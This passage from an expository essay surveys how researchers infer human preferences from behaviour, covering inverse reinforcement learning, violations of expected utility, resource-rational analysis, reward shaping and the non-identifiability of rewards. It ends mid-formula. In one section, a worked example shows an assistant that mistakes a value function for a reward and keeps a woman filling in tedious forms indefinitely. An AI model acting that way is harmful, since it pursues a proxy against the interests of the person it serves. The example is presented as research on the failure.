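$$\frac{C}{\tau}+R\,\tau,\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\quad \tau=\sqrt{C/R}$$

In the model, a person who waits six days between posts should wait only three if likes become four times as frequent, and people learn this gradually from the likes they receive rather than calculating it.

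The timing of people's posts fitted this account, but likes and posts could rise together for other reasons. Someone on a beautiful holiday has more to post, and her friends may like the pictures more. Lindström and colleagues ran an online experiment with 176 people in which they varied the number of likes. The results supported a causal effect of likes on how quickly people posted. The study is some of the best evidence that reward learning operates in everyday life. However, it concerns only the timing of posts, and the researchers chose likes as the reward in advance, much as experimenters choose points in laboratory tasks.

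### Foresight that varies with the situation

In most of the models above, people look equally far ahead in every situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026). They used two simulated tasks that resemble everyday behaviour more closely than a bandit task. In one, 52 people crossed a road with traffic, and in the other, 47 overtook cars on a motorway. The model has one reward function and several policies that plan to different depths, and mixes the policies in proportions that depend on the current situation.

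| Model | Actions predicted, crossing | Actions predicted, overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

On the crossing task, most of the gain came from putting any limit on foresight, while on the motorway, more of it came from letting the depth vary. Direct imitation still predicted individual actions best, though on the motorway a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did equally well. But when the models had to complete whole episodes by themselves, the variable-depth model came slightly closer than direct imitation to people's success rates. This suggests that a reward function helps a model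 behave sensibly after its own small errors have put it in a new situation.

Kim and colleagues cannot observe planning depth directly, so the mixture may reflect something else that changes with the traffic, such as attention or fear. They propose testing their interpretation by putting people under time pressure, which should make them plan less far ahead.

### Observations missing from the record

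Medical records raise the opposite problem, because doctors often know more than the records contain. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues give an example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Suppose doctors correctly give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, an analyst may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time.

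Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors are nearly optimal, and ask how much hidden information would be needed to make their decisions look that way. They first estimate one reward function for all patients, then keep it fixed and add adjustments for each patient, with a penalty that keeps these as small as possible. In simulations, hiding more information required larger adjustments, as it should. The average size was 1.1 or 1.2 when they hid one yes-or-no fact, and 2.7 when they hid two independent facts.

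They also applied the method to treatments for low blood pressure in intensive care. Given all the recorded information, the ordinary model matched 63% of doctors' actions, and the adjustments raised this to 89%. When the researchers hid everything except the time, the ordinary model matched 55%, and the adjustments had to be more than twice as large.

The method fits the adjustments to the same patient's treatment that they are then used to explain, so the 89% does not measure predictive accuracy. It can fit up to 120 numbers per patient, although the penalty keeps most of them small. If two doctors treat identical patients differently out of habit, the method will also count the difference as missing information. The size of the adjustments therefore measures how much information would have to be missing if the doctors were right, and other evidence is needed to establish whether they were.

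### One reward function for each study

Zurcher's reward function covers engines, the one in Google Maps covers roads, and the one for Mexican parents covers schooling, children and income. In each case, the researchers chose in advance which features could matter and left out the rest of the person's life. The success of these models could fit either a single utility function behind all of a person's decisions or separate, unreconciled goals and habits for work, travel and family. To tell which is right, researchers would have to follow the same people across several areas of life and check whether, for example, the value someone puts on an hour when choosing a route also predicts which job she takes.

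## Whether departures from the model are mistakes or preferences

Suppose researchers studied one woman's decisions in several areas of her life and found that she values an hour at 30 euros when she chooses a job but at 5 euros when she chooses a route to work. There may be no single utility function that covers both decisions. She may also have one but give her route little thought, or she may enjoy driving, so that both choices are what she wants.

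Someone whose answers to Allais's two questions violate the axioms of expected utility may have made a mistake, or her answers may reflect what she prefers, perhaps because she would hate to give up a certain gain and end with nothing. Her choices alone don't show which. Researchers have therefore studied what people do when they see the contradiction, and whether the same patterns appear when no preference could explain them.

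### Kosoy's defence of the agent model

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls the objection that humans have no utility function "deeply unconvincing". She suspects that much of the research behind it doesn't replicate. Her main argument is that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and that someone who learns about a bias starts to behave differently unless the bias is too minor to be worth the effort. She concludes that irrationality comes from some combination of limited computation or information, errors that vanish in the long run, and random noise, and is not a basic fact about human preferences.

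Her suspicion about replication doesn't hold for some of the best-known results, since Kahneman and Tversky's findings on risky choices have replicated well. Her main argument doesn't depend on that suspicion.

A learner's regret is the gap between the reward it earns and the reward it would have earned by following the best policy from the start. Suppose a woman who is new to a city eats at the worse of two restaurants ten times before she settles on the better one, and each of those meals gives her 1 unit less utility than the better restaurant would have. Her average regret is 0.1 per meal after 100 meals and 0.01 after 1,000. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that the average regret of any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm must vanish in the limit, given some natural set of initial beliefs. On this view, the woman's later choices show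 her preferences, because she made the early ones while she was still learning about the restaurants.

This helps less with decisions that people make only once or twice. Kosoy points out that most known guarantees of vanishing regret assume the learner can recover from every mistake, while the real world contains traps, such as jumping off a cliff. Choosing a profession or having a child is less final, but people make such decisions too few times for their errors to disappear in the long run, even though these decisions may reveal a lot about what they value.

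### Studies that let people revise their choices

Savage's own answers to Allais's questions violated his theory. After thinking it over, he changed one answer and wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested in 1974 whether other people would do the same. They asked 29 people hypothetical questions like Allais's and Ellsberg's. They then gave them arguments for and against Savage's principle that an outcome common to both options should not affect the choice, and let them answer again. Most of those who had violated the principle kept their original choices.

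The earlier study had a tiny sample and no money at stake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a larger test with real payments. They first explained six axioms using coloured circles in place of lotteries, including transitivity, independence and the rule against choosing a plainly worse lottery. For each axiom, participants decided whether to have a computer apply it for them or to choose for themselves. If someone accepted transitivity and preferred A to B and B to C, for example, the computer would choose A over C for them.

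Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time. To check that they weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would give this person C over A. Participants accepted these about 10% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck report in their online appendix that 60% of participants accepted all six axioms and 64.5% accepted none of the opposites.

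The participants then chose between lotteries in problems where their choices could violate the axioms. Those who had accepted an axiom violated it about as often as those who had not. When a participant's choice conflicted with an axiom she had accepted, the researchers showed her both and let her change either, both or neither.

| Response to the conflict | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the axiom | 47% |
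| Gave up the axiom | 13% |
| Left the conflict in place | Just over a third |

When people resolved a conflict by changing only one side, they kept the axiom and revised their choice nearly four times out of five, which supports Kosoy. The people who left the conflict in place are harder to interpret. No prize exceeded 30 dollars, so they may have thought the conflict too minor to fix, which is an exception Kosoy allows. But with that exception her claim fits any result, because a revised choice counts as a mistake and an unrevised one counts as trivial. To make the claim testable, she would have to say in advance how much people must lose from a bias before they correct it.

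A shorter online version of the experiment raises another doubt, because participants who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom. They may have chosen more carelessly to begin with, but they may also have been more willing to defer to a rule that looked official.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a modified design. They dropped the opposite rules, because sensible axioms may look more attractive beside absurd ones. They let participants reconsider all their choices, whether or not these conflicted with an axiom. They also displayed both lotteries in a way that showed what each would pay in every case:

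| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 0 euros | 30 euros | 9 euros | 0 euros |
| Second lottery | 9 euros | 9 euros | 0 euros | 30 euros |

Two lotteries each offer a 20% chance of 30 euros. The first also offers a 42% chance of 9 euros and the second only a 38% chance, so the first is better. But the same draw decides both lotteries, and in one outcome the first pays nothing while the second pays 30 euros. Someone who wants to avoid the regret of missing that prize may deliberately choose the second. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 participants chose the worse lottery.

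Herweg and colleagues counted a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the participant later changed her choices and ended up endorsing the axiom, and as intentional if she kept violating it and did not endorse it in the end. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. Intentional violations significantly outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except the rule against choosing a plainly worse lottery. They could classify nearly half of their participants, of whom 24% never violated an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% intentionally violated at least one.

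The two studies tested partly different axioms, and each design may have influenced the answers. Coloured circles hide any reason a person might have for breaking an axiom, while the table of outcomes draws attention to regret. Herweg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which regret had much less effect when the same lotteries were described in words. If the wish to avoid regret depends on how the lotteries are presented, it is hard to count as a stable preference. Herweg and colleagues also report that people who get a chance to reconsider, without any lesson about axioms, tend to move closer to expected utility. So some violations are clearly mistakes and others seem to be intentional, but the proportions vary too much to apply to choices outside these experiments.

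Even an intentional violation can fit some utility function, because "nothing, when I could have had 30" and "nothing, whichever I chose" can count as different outcomes. But then, as with decoys, an analyst has to know all the options a person had to learn anything from their choice.

### Thinking as a cost

Limited computation, the first of Kosoy's explanations, has a detailed theory of its own. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that people use the mental procedure $h$ with the best balance between the quality of its results and the effort it takes:

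$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[u(\text{outcome})\,|\,h\right]-\text{cost}(h)\right)$$

Here $u$ is the person's utility function, and the candidates for $h$ are the procedures her brain can carry out. The theory can explain some biases as the result of stopping a procedure at the right time. One is anchoring, where an irrelevant starting number pulls a person's estimate towards it.

Suppose a man estimates how many minutes a journey takes, starting from a number that is 20 too high. Each step of thought removes a fifth of the remaining error, and he minds the effort of each step as much as one minute of error. The first step removes 4 minutes of error, so it is well worth the effort. After seven steps the error is 4.2 minutes, and he stops because an eighth would remove only 0.8. If he had started 20 too low, he would have stopped 4.2 too low, so his answer depends on the starting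 number even though he used his time as well as possible. If he minded the effort twice as much, he would stop after four steps with an error of 8.2 minutes.

The theory therefore predicts that the bias will be larger when slow answers are penalised more heavily and smaller when errors are. Lieder and colleagues varied both penalties in experiments published in 2018 and found both effects. An analyst who accepts the explanation can keep the utility function and attribute the bias to the planner.

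Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise utility models of people but recommend Lieder and Griffiths' theory over the usual softmax rule. They point out that softmax treats errors as random noise, whereas people's errors are systematic. Listing known biases one by one doesn't solve the problem, because researchers may have missed some. A machine could instead learn people's biases together with their preferences, but without some limit on which biases are possible, it couldn't rule out that a person is trying to get as little of what she wants as she can. Lieder and Griffiths' theory supplies such a limit, because nobody would make the effort to think harder in order to choose worse.

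The limit disappears if the analyst can choose the costs freely. The analyst can then make any behaviour optimal by assigning zero cost to the procedure the person used and a very high cost to every other procedure. This is the same problem as the trivial reward function, but in the cost term. Lieder and Griffiths present their approach as a method for building models, which researchers then have to test one by one. Such a model is testable if the costs come from another source, such as response times, or if the researcher estimates them in one situation and uses them to predict behaviour in another.

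One way to test whether departures from the model are mistakes is to raise the stakes, which should make people think longer and make fewer errors. Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi for anchoring and several other biases, and some of the students could earn more than a month's income for correct answers. With the highest stakes, students took about 40% longer to answer, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. Reluctance to spend time therefore can't have been the main cause of these errors. The students may not have known a better procedure, so that more effort with the one they had was of little use. Not knowing a better procedure still counts as a limit on computation, but the result undermines the assumption that people correct a bias as soon as enough money depends on it.

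### Complicated options without risk

Ryan Oprea, an economist, tested whether people show the patterns of prospect theory even when preferences about risk could not produce them. In an experiment published in 2024, he showed participants descriptions of 100 boxes, some of which contained money. A "lottery" paid the contents of one box, drawn at random. A "mirror" paid the average contents of all the boxes, for certain. If 10 boxes contain $25 each and the rest are empty, the lottery is a 10% chance of $25, and the mirror is a complicated way of describing $2.50. The mirror is worth exactly $2.50 to a person, however much they like or dislike risk.

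On average, participants valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. They overvalued mirrors when few boxes contained money and undervalued them when most did, as if they were weighting probabilities, although mirrors involved none. They also showed a pattern like loss aversion where no loss was possible. The participants who departed most from the right answer for mirrors tended to show the same departures for lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of evaluating complicated options rather than from preferences about risk. If so, an analyst who builds probability weights into someone's values is mistaking that person's difficulty with averages for a preference.

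Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues re-examined the data in 2025 and objected that 75% of the participants had failed at least one question that checked whether they understood the task. The others valued mirrors more or less correctly but still showed the patterns of prospect theory with lotteries. The critics also warned against relying on averages, because answers could only lie between zero and the largest prize. Suppose one participant in five answers at random between 0 and 25 dollars and the others are right. The average value of the 2.50 mirror is then

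$$0.8\times 2.50+0.2\times 12.50=4.50$$

By the same calculation, the average value of a mirror with 90 full boxes is 20.50 instead of 22.50. A few random answers therefore look like probability weighting, even though the median participant makes no error.

Oprea stands by his interpretation, and part of it holds up despite the criticism. People who answer at random because a task is too hard are making mistakes, and it would still be wrong to read their average answer as a preference. But someone who misread a mirror as a lottery provides no evidence about why people weight probabilities in real lotteries. And if people who understand both tasks show the patterns only with lotteries, risk must matter to them in some way that complexity doesn't explain. The experiment shows that confusion can produce the patterns prospect theory describes, but it doesn't establish how much of people's behaviour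 in ordinary lotteries is due to confusion.

### Preferences that people construct

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they need them, whereas each reading so far has assumed that the preferences exist before anyone asks about them. They also argue that a ranking omits what those values mean to the person. A woman may turn down a job because taking it would be disloyal to her colleagues. A utility function can rank the job below her present one, but it doesn't represent the concept of loyalty she would apply to the next offer.

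Experiments on prices give some support to the idea that people construct preferences on the spot. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered far more than students with low ones, but nearly all the students offered more for the better of two similar products. Each student's prices were consistent with one another even though an irrelevant number had influenced their level, so consistent choices don't prove that a utility function existed before the first question. The size of the effect is in doubt, because Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects of this kind in 2012.

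Constructing a preference can also mean calculating it. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that many values are means to more basic ones, so that people can work them out as the need arises. He is confident that a politician's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because scorpions threaten things that almost everyone cares about. In his account, the value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic reward $r(o)$ plus the difference that it makes to other outcomes $x_i$:

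$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

Take his example of a woman called Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose flu has a value of −10 for her, and she believes that the vaccine reduces her risk from 40% to 10%. The vaccine has no intrinsic reward, so its value to her is

$$V(\text{vaccine})=0+\left[0.1\times(-10)-0.4\times(-10)\right]=3$$

If someone convinces Miriam that the vaccine doesn't work, its value to her falls to 0. This changes her preference but not her reward function. An analyst who treated every state she seeks as rewarding in itself would wrongly conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated, and could not infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

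This answers part of the objection, because a reinforcement-learning agent that plans also works out values as it needs them. A constructed preference would count against the model if it depended on something irrelevant to the person's goals, such as the digits of a social security number. Even then, the person may have made an error in calculating the value. De Font-Reaulx's argument is also stronger for derived values than for basic ones. It explains why people want vaccines and empty bedrooms, but it doesn't show that everyone weighs health against loyalty or freedom at a fixed rate.

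### Several values, several selves

People sometimes have no such rate. The woman choosing between music and law, for example, stays torn when law pays slightly more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such values incommensurable and suggest models that don't score every option on a single scale. One such model gives each option a separate score for each value. Suppose music scores 9 for meaning and 4 for security, and law scores 5 and 8. If she prefers one option to another only when it is at least as good on both values and better on one, she has no preference between the two careers. A higher salary that raises law's security score to 8.5 makes law better than before, but still not better than music.

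A person forced to choose between two conflicting values will pick one, and to an analyst this will look like any other choice. If she picks each side half the time over many such dilemmas, an analyst using a softmax model would infer that the two sides have equal utility and predict that any improvement to one side will make her choose it more often. But if her values are incommensurable, a small improvement may change nothing. Experimenters could test this by slightly improving one option, provided they can distinguish no change in how often she chooses it from a very small change.

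The conflict can also be between two selves in the same person. *Whose Ally Is Your Agent* (Schrage, 2026) describes a dieter who buys ice cream and eats it at midnight as two actors with different information, time horizons and utility functions. This is a version of Richard Thaler's planner-doer model, in which one self chooses and another bears the consequences. Schrage connects it to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on commitment devices, such as hiding one's cigarettes or paying into a savings account reserved for Christmas.

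The best evidence for divided selves comes from people who choose to restrict their own future choices. An agent with one fixed utility function, which cares only about what it ends up with, never gains by losing an option, because it can always leave the option unused. Yet when Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a Philippine bank to offer customers an account that locked away their savings, 28% opened one, although it paid no extra interest. They may have expected a later self to spend the money. They may also have wanted an excuse to refuse relatives who asked for a loan, a motive that an agent with a single utility function could have too.

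Selves that exist at the same time can disagree without making the person easy to exploit. *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that prefers whichever pizza topping it already has, pepperoni or mushroom. It never trades one for the other, so nobody can make money by leading it through a cycle of trades. No utility function over toppings describes these preferences, but they can be modelled as those of two sub-agents with different tastes, each able to veto a trade.

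By contrast, *Why Not Subagents?*, a later essay also titled "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences", argues that sub-agents that veto each other's trades miss out on gains, so they have a reason to reach an agreement. Suppose two kinds of offer are equally likely. The first gives one sub-agent 3 and takes 1 from the other, and the second does the reverse. If each vetoes the offers that hurt it, both get nothing. If they agree in advance to accept every offer, each gains an average of 1 per offer, and together they behave like a single agent that maximises the sum of their utilities.

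This is a good reason to expect sub-agents to merge if they can make binding agreements, but the sub-agents within a person often can't. A dieter in a shop can't hold herself to a promise about what she will eat at midnight. For the same reason, people hide their cigarettes or lock up their savings. How closely a person resembles a single agent may therefore depend on whether she has ways to commit herself in advance.

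Kosoy's framework can accommodate bargaining between several utility functions. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she lists Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of several expected utilities, among the useful departures from ordinary expected utility. Suppose a person's two sub-agents are choosing a plan for the evening. The first plan gives them utilities of 6 and 1, the second gives them 3 and 3, and the third gives them 1 and 6. The products are 6, 9 and 6, so they choose the second plan, although its sum is the lowest. A coin toss between the first and third plans is better still, because each sub-agent then expects 3.5 and the product is 12.25. The person therefore prefers the coin toss to either plan for certain, which violates the independence axiom.

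Kosoy maintains that mathematicians can still recast such cases in the form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, as a game against an imaginary opponent. This is a fair answer to the objection that the mathematics can't handle divided preferences. It helps less with describing people, because the analyst must then find out how many sub-agents a person has, what each wants and how they bargain. Each of these unknowns makes it easier to fit the model to any behaviour.

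### Whether alignment presupposes definite values

Kosoy's research programme aims to build an AI that reliably learns its user's values and acts on them. This aim suggests an argument for the agent model that needs no experiments. Asking whether an AI is aligned with someone means asking whether it pursues what she values. That question has an answer only if her values are definite enough for the AI to get them right or wrong. Anyone who denies that people have even roughly definite values must therefore give up the question too.

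The argument can't show that people fit the model. A doctor who wants to follow a patient's wishes needs the patient to have wishes, but the patient may still have no view on some treatments. If people turned out to have no definite values in some area, we should conclude that alignment with their values has no clear meaning there.

We can also ask whether a departure from the model is a mistake without assuming that the person has a utility function. Their values only need to be definite enough to rule out some actions, even if they don't determine a best one. A woman who can't rank a career in music against one in law may still prefer law with a higher salary to law with a lower one. An AI that talked her out of the higher salary for no reason would then be acting against her values, but one that helped her into either career might not be.

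Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and define alignment without reference to anyone's utility function. They would align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate those standards. The standards may be vague, and people will disagree about them. But under this proposal, we can ask whether a system is aligned without first accepting the agent model of human behaviour.

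The argument works better as a defence of a research practice. In her comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy says she starts with whatever simplifying assumptions the problem needs, as long as part of the core difficulty remains, and relaxes them once she has a solution. One of her early schemes required that the best action always be the one the user was most likely to take. A later scheme required only that the user sometimes take the best action and never fall into a trap. Work of this kind can make progress even if its first assumptions about people are false.

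Kosoy also thinks a productive objection to expected utility should offer a demonstrably better alternative, or a concrete problem that nobody can solve without one. That is a reasonable standard for choosing mathematical tools. Critics have partly met it for describing people, since models that let one gamble affect the value of another already predict choices better than expected utility does. But those models don't identify what a person would want if she weren't making a mistake, and an analyst trying to recover her values has to assume something about that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Such tasks probably include choosing a route, but perhaps not choosing between two careers.

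## Recovering values from behaviour

An analyst who wants to know what a person values can start with the easier case, where he already knows how she plans and chooses, including the mistakes she makes, and only her reward function is unknown.

An invented world with three states shows how an analyst can try to infer a reward from behaviour. At home, a woman can stay in or board a bus, and boarding has a reward of −1 because of the fare. On the bus, she can ride to the beach or get off and walk home. At the beach, she swims and then goes home. The analyst wants to find the reward $R$ of the swim, and all other rewards are 0. The woman's discount factor is 0.9. She chooses actions by the softmax rule with an inverse temperature of 1, but plans as if she will always take the best action.

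### The inference step by step

The analyst picks a candidate, say $R=3$, and works out the policy it implies. A trip brings −1 at once and 3 two steps later, and after three steps she is home again, so being at home has a value of

$$V(\text{home})=\frac{-1+0.9^2\times 3}{1-0.9^3}\approx 5.28$$

Boarding the bus has a value of about 5.28, and staying in for one more step has 0.9 times that value, or 4.75. Under the softmax rule, the difference of 0.53 gives a 63% chance of boarding.

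He then compares the policy with the record. Suppose she was at home ten times and boarded the bus on eight of them. Under this candidate, the record has a probability of $0.63^8\times 0.37^2$, or about 0.0034. He does the same for other candidates and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(r\,|\,\text{data})\;\propto\;\Pr(r)\prod_t \pi_r(a_t|s_t)$$

If he starts with three equally probable candidates, he gets these results:

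| Reward of the swim | Chance of boarding | Likelihood of the record | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.0005 | 8% |
| 3 | 63% | 0.0034 | 52% |
| 10 | 93% | 0.0026 | 40% |

Ten choices give little evidence for favouring 3 over 10 or the reverse. If she boarded 80 times out of 100, 3 would be about twelve times as probable as 10, and a candidate near 6 would be more probable than either, because with that value she would board about 80% of the time. When many rewards are unknown, there are too many combinations to try them all, so the analyst improves one candidate in small steps, as researchers did for Harold Zurcher's bus engines and for Google Maps.

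### What stays undetermined

As in the earlier examples, an analyst who doesn't know the inverse temperature can't determine the scale of the rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves behaviour unchanged if the process never ends, but can change it if the process can end. In the Google Maps model, for example, drivers stop receiving negative rewards when they arrive. If an analyst added enough to make the reward for every road segment positive, drivers would do best never to arrive.

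A less obvious ambiguity is potential shaping. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a whole course of events, each potential that one step adds is subtracted again by the next step, so only the first one is left:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\left[\beta\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

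Everything that can happen from a given starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. Softmax choices don't change either, because the values of all the actions in a state shift by the same amount.

Suppose the swim's true reward is 10, and the potentials are 0 for home, 9 for the bus and 10 for the beach.

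| State and action | Next state | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay in | Home | 0 | 0 |
| Home, board the bus | Bus | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 |
| Bus, ride on | Beach | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Bus, get off | Home | 0 | 0 − 9 = −9 |
| Beach, swim | Home | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

With the shaped rewards, she loves boarding buses and gets nothing from swimming. Yet she boards 93% of the time under either reward function, and we couldn't tell which is right however long we watched her in this environment.

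The two reward functions lead to different behaviour when her environment or her foresight changes. If the bus company rerouted the bus to bring her straight home, she would board 27% of the time with the true rewards and 98% with the shaped ones. If the bus still went to the beach but her discount factor fell to 0.3, she would board 48% of the time with the true rewards and 99% with the shaped ones.

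Some changes to the environment still leave a person's values ambiguous. After the rerouting, the analyst still can't tell whether she dislikes paying the fare or sitting on the bus, because she never does one without the other. He would need to observe her in another environment, such as one in which she pays and then half the time finds the bus too full to board.

Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved the general result in 2021 for the version of softmax choice in which the agent earns a bonus for varied behaviour. Under certain conditions, the agent's policies in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determine the reward function up to a constant. For people, changing the environment is more practical, because an analyst can't set someone's discount factor, and comparing a patient person with an impatient one requires assuming that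 they enjoy the same things.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for choosing the environments. It first uses observations of an expert in each available environment to estimate the rewards roughly. It then repeatedly picks the environment in which the expert's choices are most sensitive to the rewards that are still uncertain. With enough data, the loss from acting on the estimated rewards shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, however many environments are available. In their experiments, the method needed as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward function.

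An experimenter could vary the road conditions for a driver in a simulator, but nobody can rearrange a person's whole life to see what she does. The guarantees also require the learner to be given the expert's inverse temperature and the features the reward depends on, both of which are harder to determine for a person than for a program.

### Means that look like ends

Even with plentiful evidence, an analyst can mistake the value function for the reward function. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the difference with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

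A common way to learn rewards can't tell these cases apart. Paul Christiano and colleagues described it in 2017. People compare two short clips of behaviour and pick the one they prefer, and the analyst assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip. But people also care about where a clip leads. Suppose two clips start in the same state $s$, and one ends in state $x$ and the other in state $y$. Marklund and colleagues assume that the person's choice depends on

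$$\left[r(s)+V(x)\right]-\left[r(s)+V(y)\right]=V(x)-V(y)$$

If a person's choice between clips $x$ and $y$ depends on $V(x)-V(y)$, but the analyst believes it depends on $r(x)-r(y)$, he will mistake the value function $V$ for the reward. With unlimited comparisons, the learned reward provably equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the method recovers a mixture of reward and value. In the bus example, being on the bus has a value of about 30 and being at home about 26, so the woman will usually prefer a clip that ends on the bus to one that ends at home, although she gets no reward from sitting on the bus.

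This error can do more harm than potential shaping, although both reward an agent for useful intermediate steps and so may help it reach the goal faster. Shaping also subtracts a state's potential when the agent leaves it, so the agent gains nothing by lingering or going round in circles. Without that subtraction, an agent that receives the value function as its reward can gain by doing either.

Marklund and colleagues show how much damage this can do in an example with three states. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a woman's ordinary days have a reward of 0. With a probability of 1% a day, she gets a chance to fill in a tedious form, which has a reward of −1 and brings her a holiday worth 100 the next day. If she always takes the holiday, a cycle lasts 102 days on average and brings her 99, or about 0.97 a day. Now suppose an assistant wrongly assigns the form a reward of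 5. It calculates that the cycle brings (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 a day, while filling in forms for ever brings 5 a day. It therefore keeps her filling in forms at −1 a day, the worst possible result.

They prove that in this example any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value, however slight, has the same effect if the holiday is valuable and rare enough. The theorem covers only this example, and they expect real learned rewards to mix the two less neatly. They still expect similar trouble wherever people can't often repeat what they enjoy but can easily repeat the unpleasant steps that lead to it, which is true of much ordinary work.

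The comparison method fails because it assumes that a person never considers what happens after the clip ends. An analyst who knew how far ahead she looks could subtract the value of what comes later, so this problem too results from not knowing the planner.

### When the planner is unknown

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an analyst who knows a person's environment and entire policy $\pi$ but not her planner. He wants to find a planner $P$ and a reward function $r$ such that $P(r)=\pi$. Further observation can't help him, because he can already predict everything she will do.

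Their first theorem is that every reward function fits. For any $r$, some planner turns it into the observed policy, for example a planner that ignores the reward and produces $\pi$ regardless. The proof takes one line, and its consequence for the inference is easy to see in the formula for the likelihood of a policy:

$$\Pr(\pi|r)=\sum_{P}\Pr(\pi|r,P)\,\Pr(P)$$

In the bus example, the analyst could calculate a likelihood because he had put all the probability on one planner. If he had no view about which planners were probable, he would have no likelihood and so couldn't update.

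For a machine that acts on the person's behalf, such ignorance can be very costly. In 2017 Tom Everitt and colleagues studied agents that see a corrupted version of their reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply their result to an agent that sees only a person's behaviour. Whatever policy $\pi$ the machine follows, for some reward function its regret, the reward it misses, is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have:

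$$\max_{r}\,\text{Regret}(\pi,r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,r}\,\text{Regret}(\pi',r)$$

Suppose an assistant chooses between two outings for a woman every day, and each has a reward between −1 and 1. The most it can lose is 2 a day, by choosing an outing worth −1 when the other is worth 1. If it knows nothing about the rewards, it can limit its worst expected loss to 1 a day by tossing a coin, and no other method guarantees a smaller loss. Under these assumptions, watching her all her life doesn't improve the guarantee.

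### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Many pairs of a planner and a reward function can fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an analyst cannot find the right pair by choosing the simplest, as scientists often do with theories that fit the same data. Their reason is that three absurd pairs are among the simplest, when a pair's complexity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

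| Planner | Reward function | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces $\pi$ | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action that $\pi$ picks, 0 for the rest | She wants to do whatever she does and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action that $\pi$ picks, 0 for the rest | She wants to avoid whatever she does and always errs |

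The second pair contains the trivial reward function that makes any behaviour optimal. All three pairs are about as simple as a pair that fits the policy can be. A program that contains a fitting pair needs only one more instruction to produce the policy, which applies the planner to the reward function, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. A few more instructions turn that description into any of the three absurd pairs, so none of them can be much longer than it.

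A fourth construction starts from a sensible pair and reverses it. If $P$ is the woman's true planner, define the opposite planner by

$$(-P)(r)=P(-r)$$

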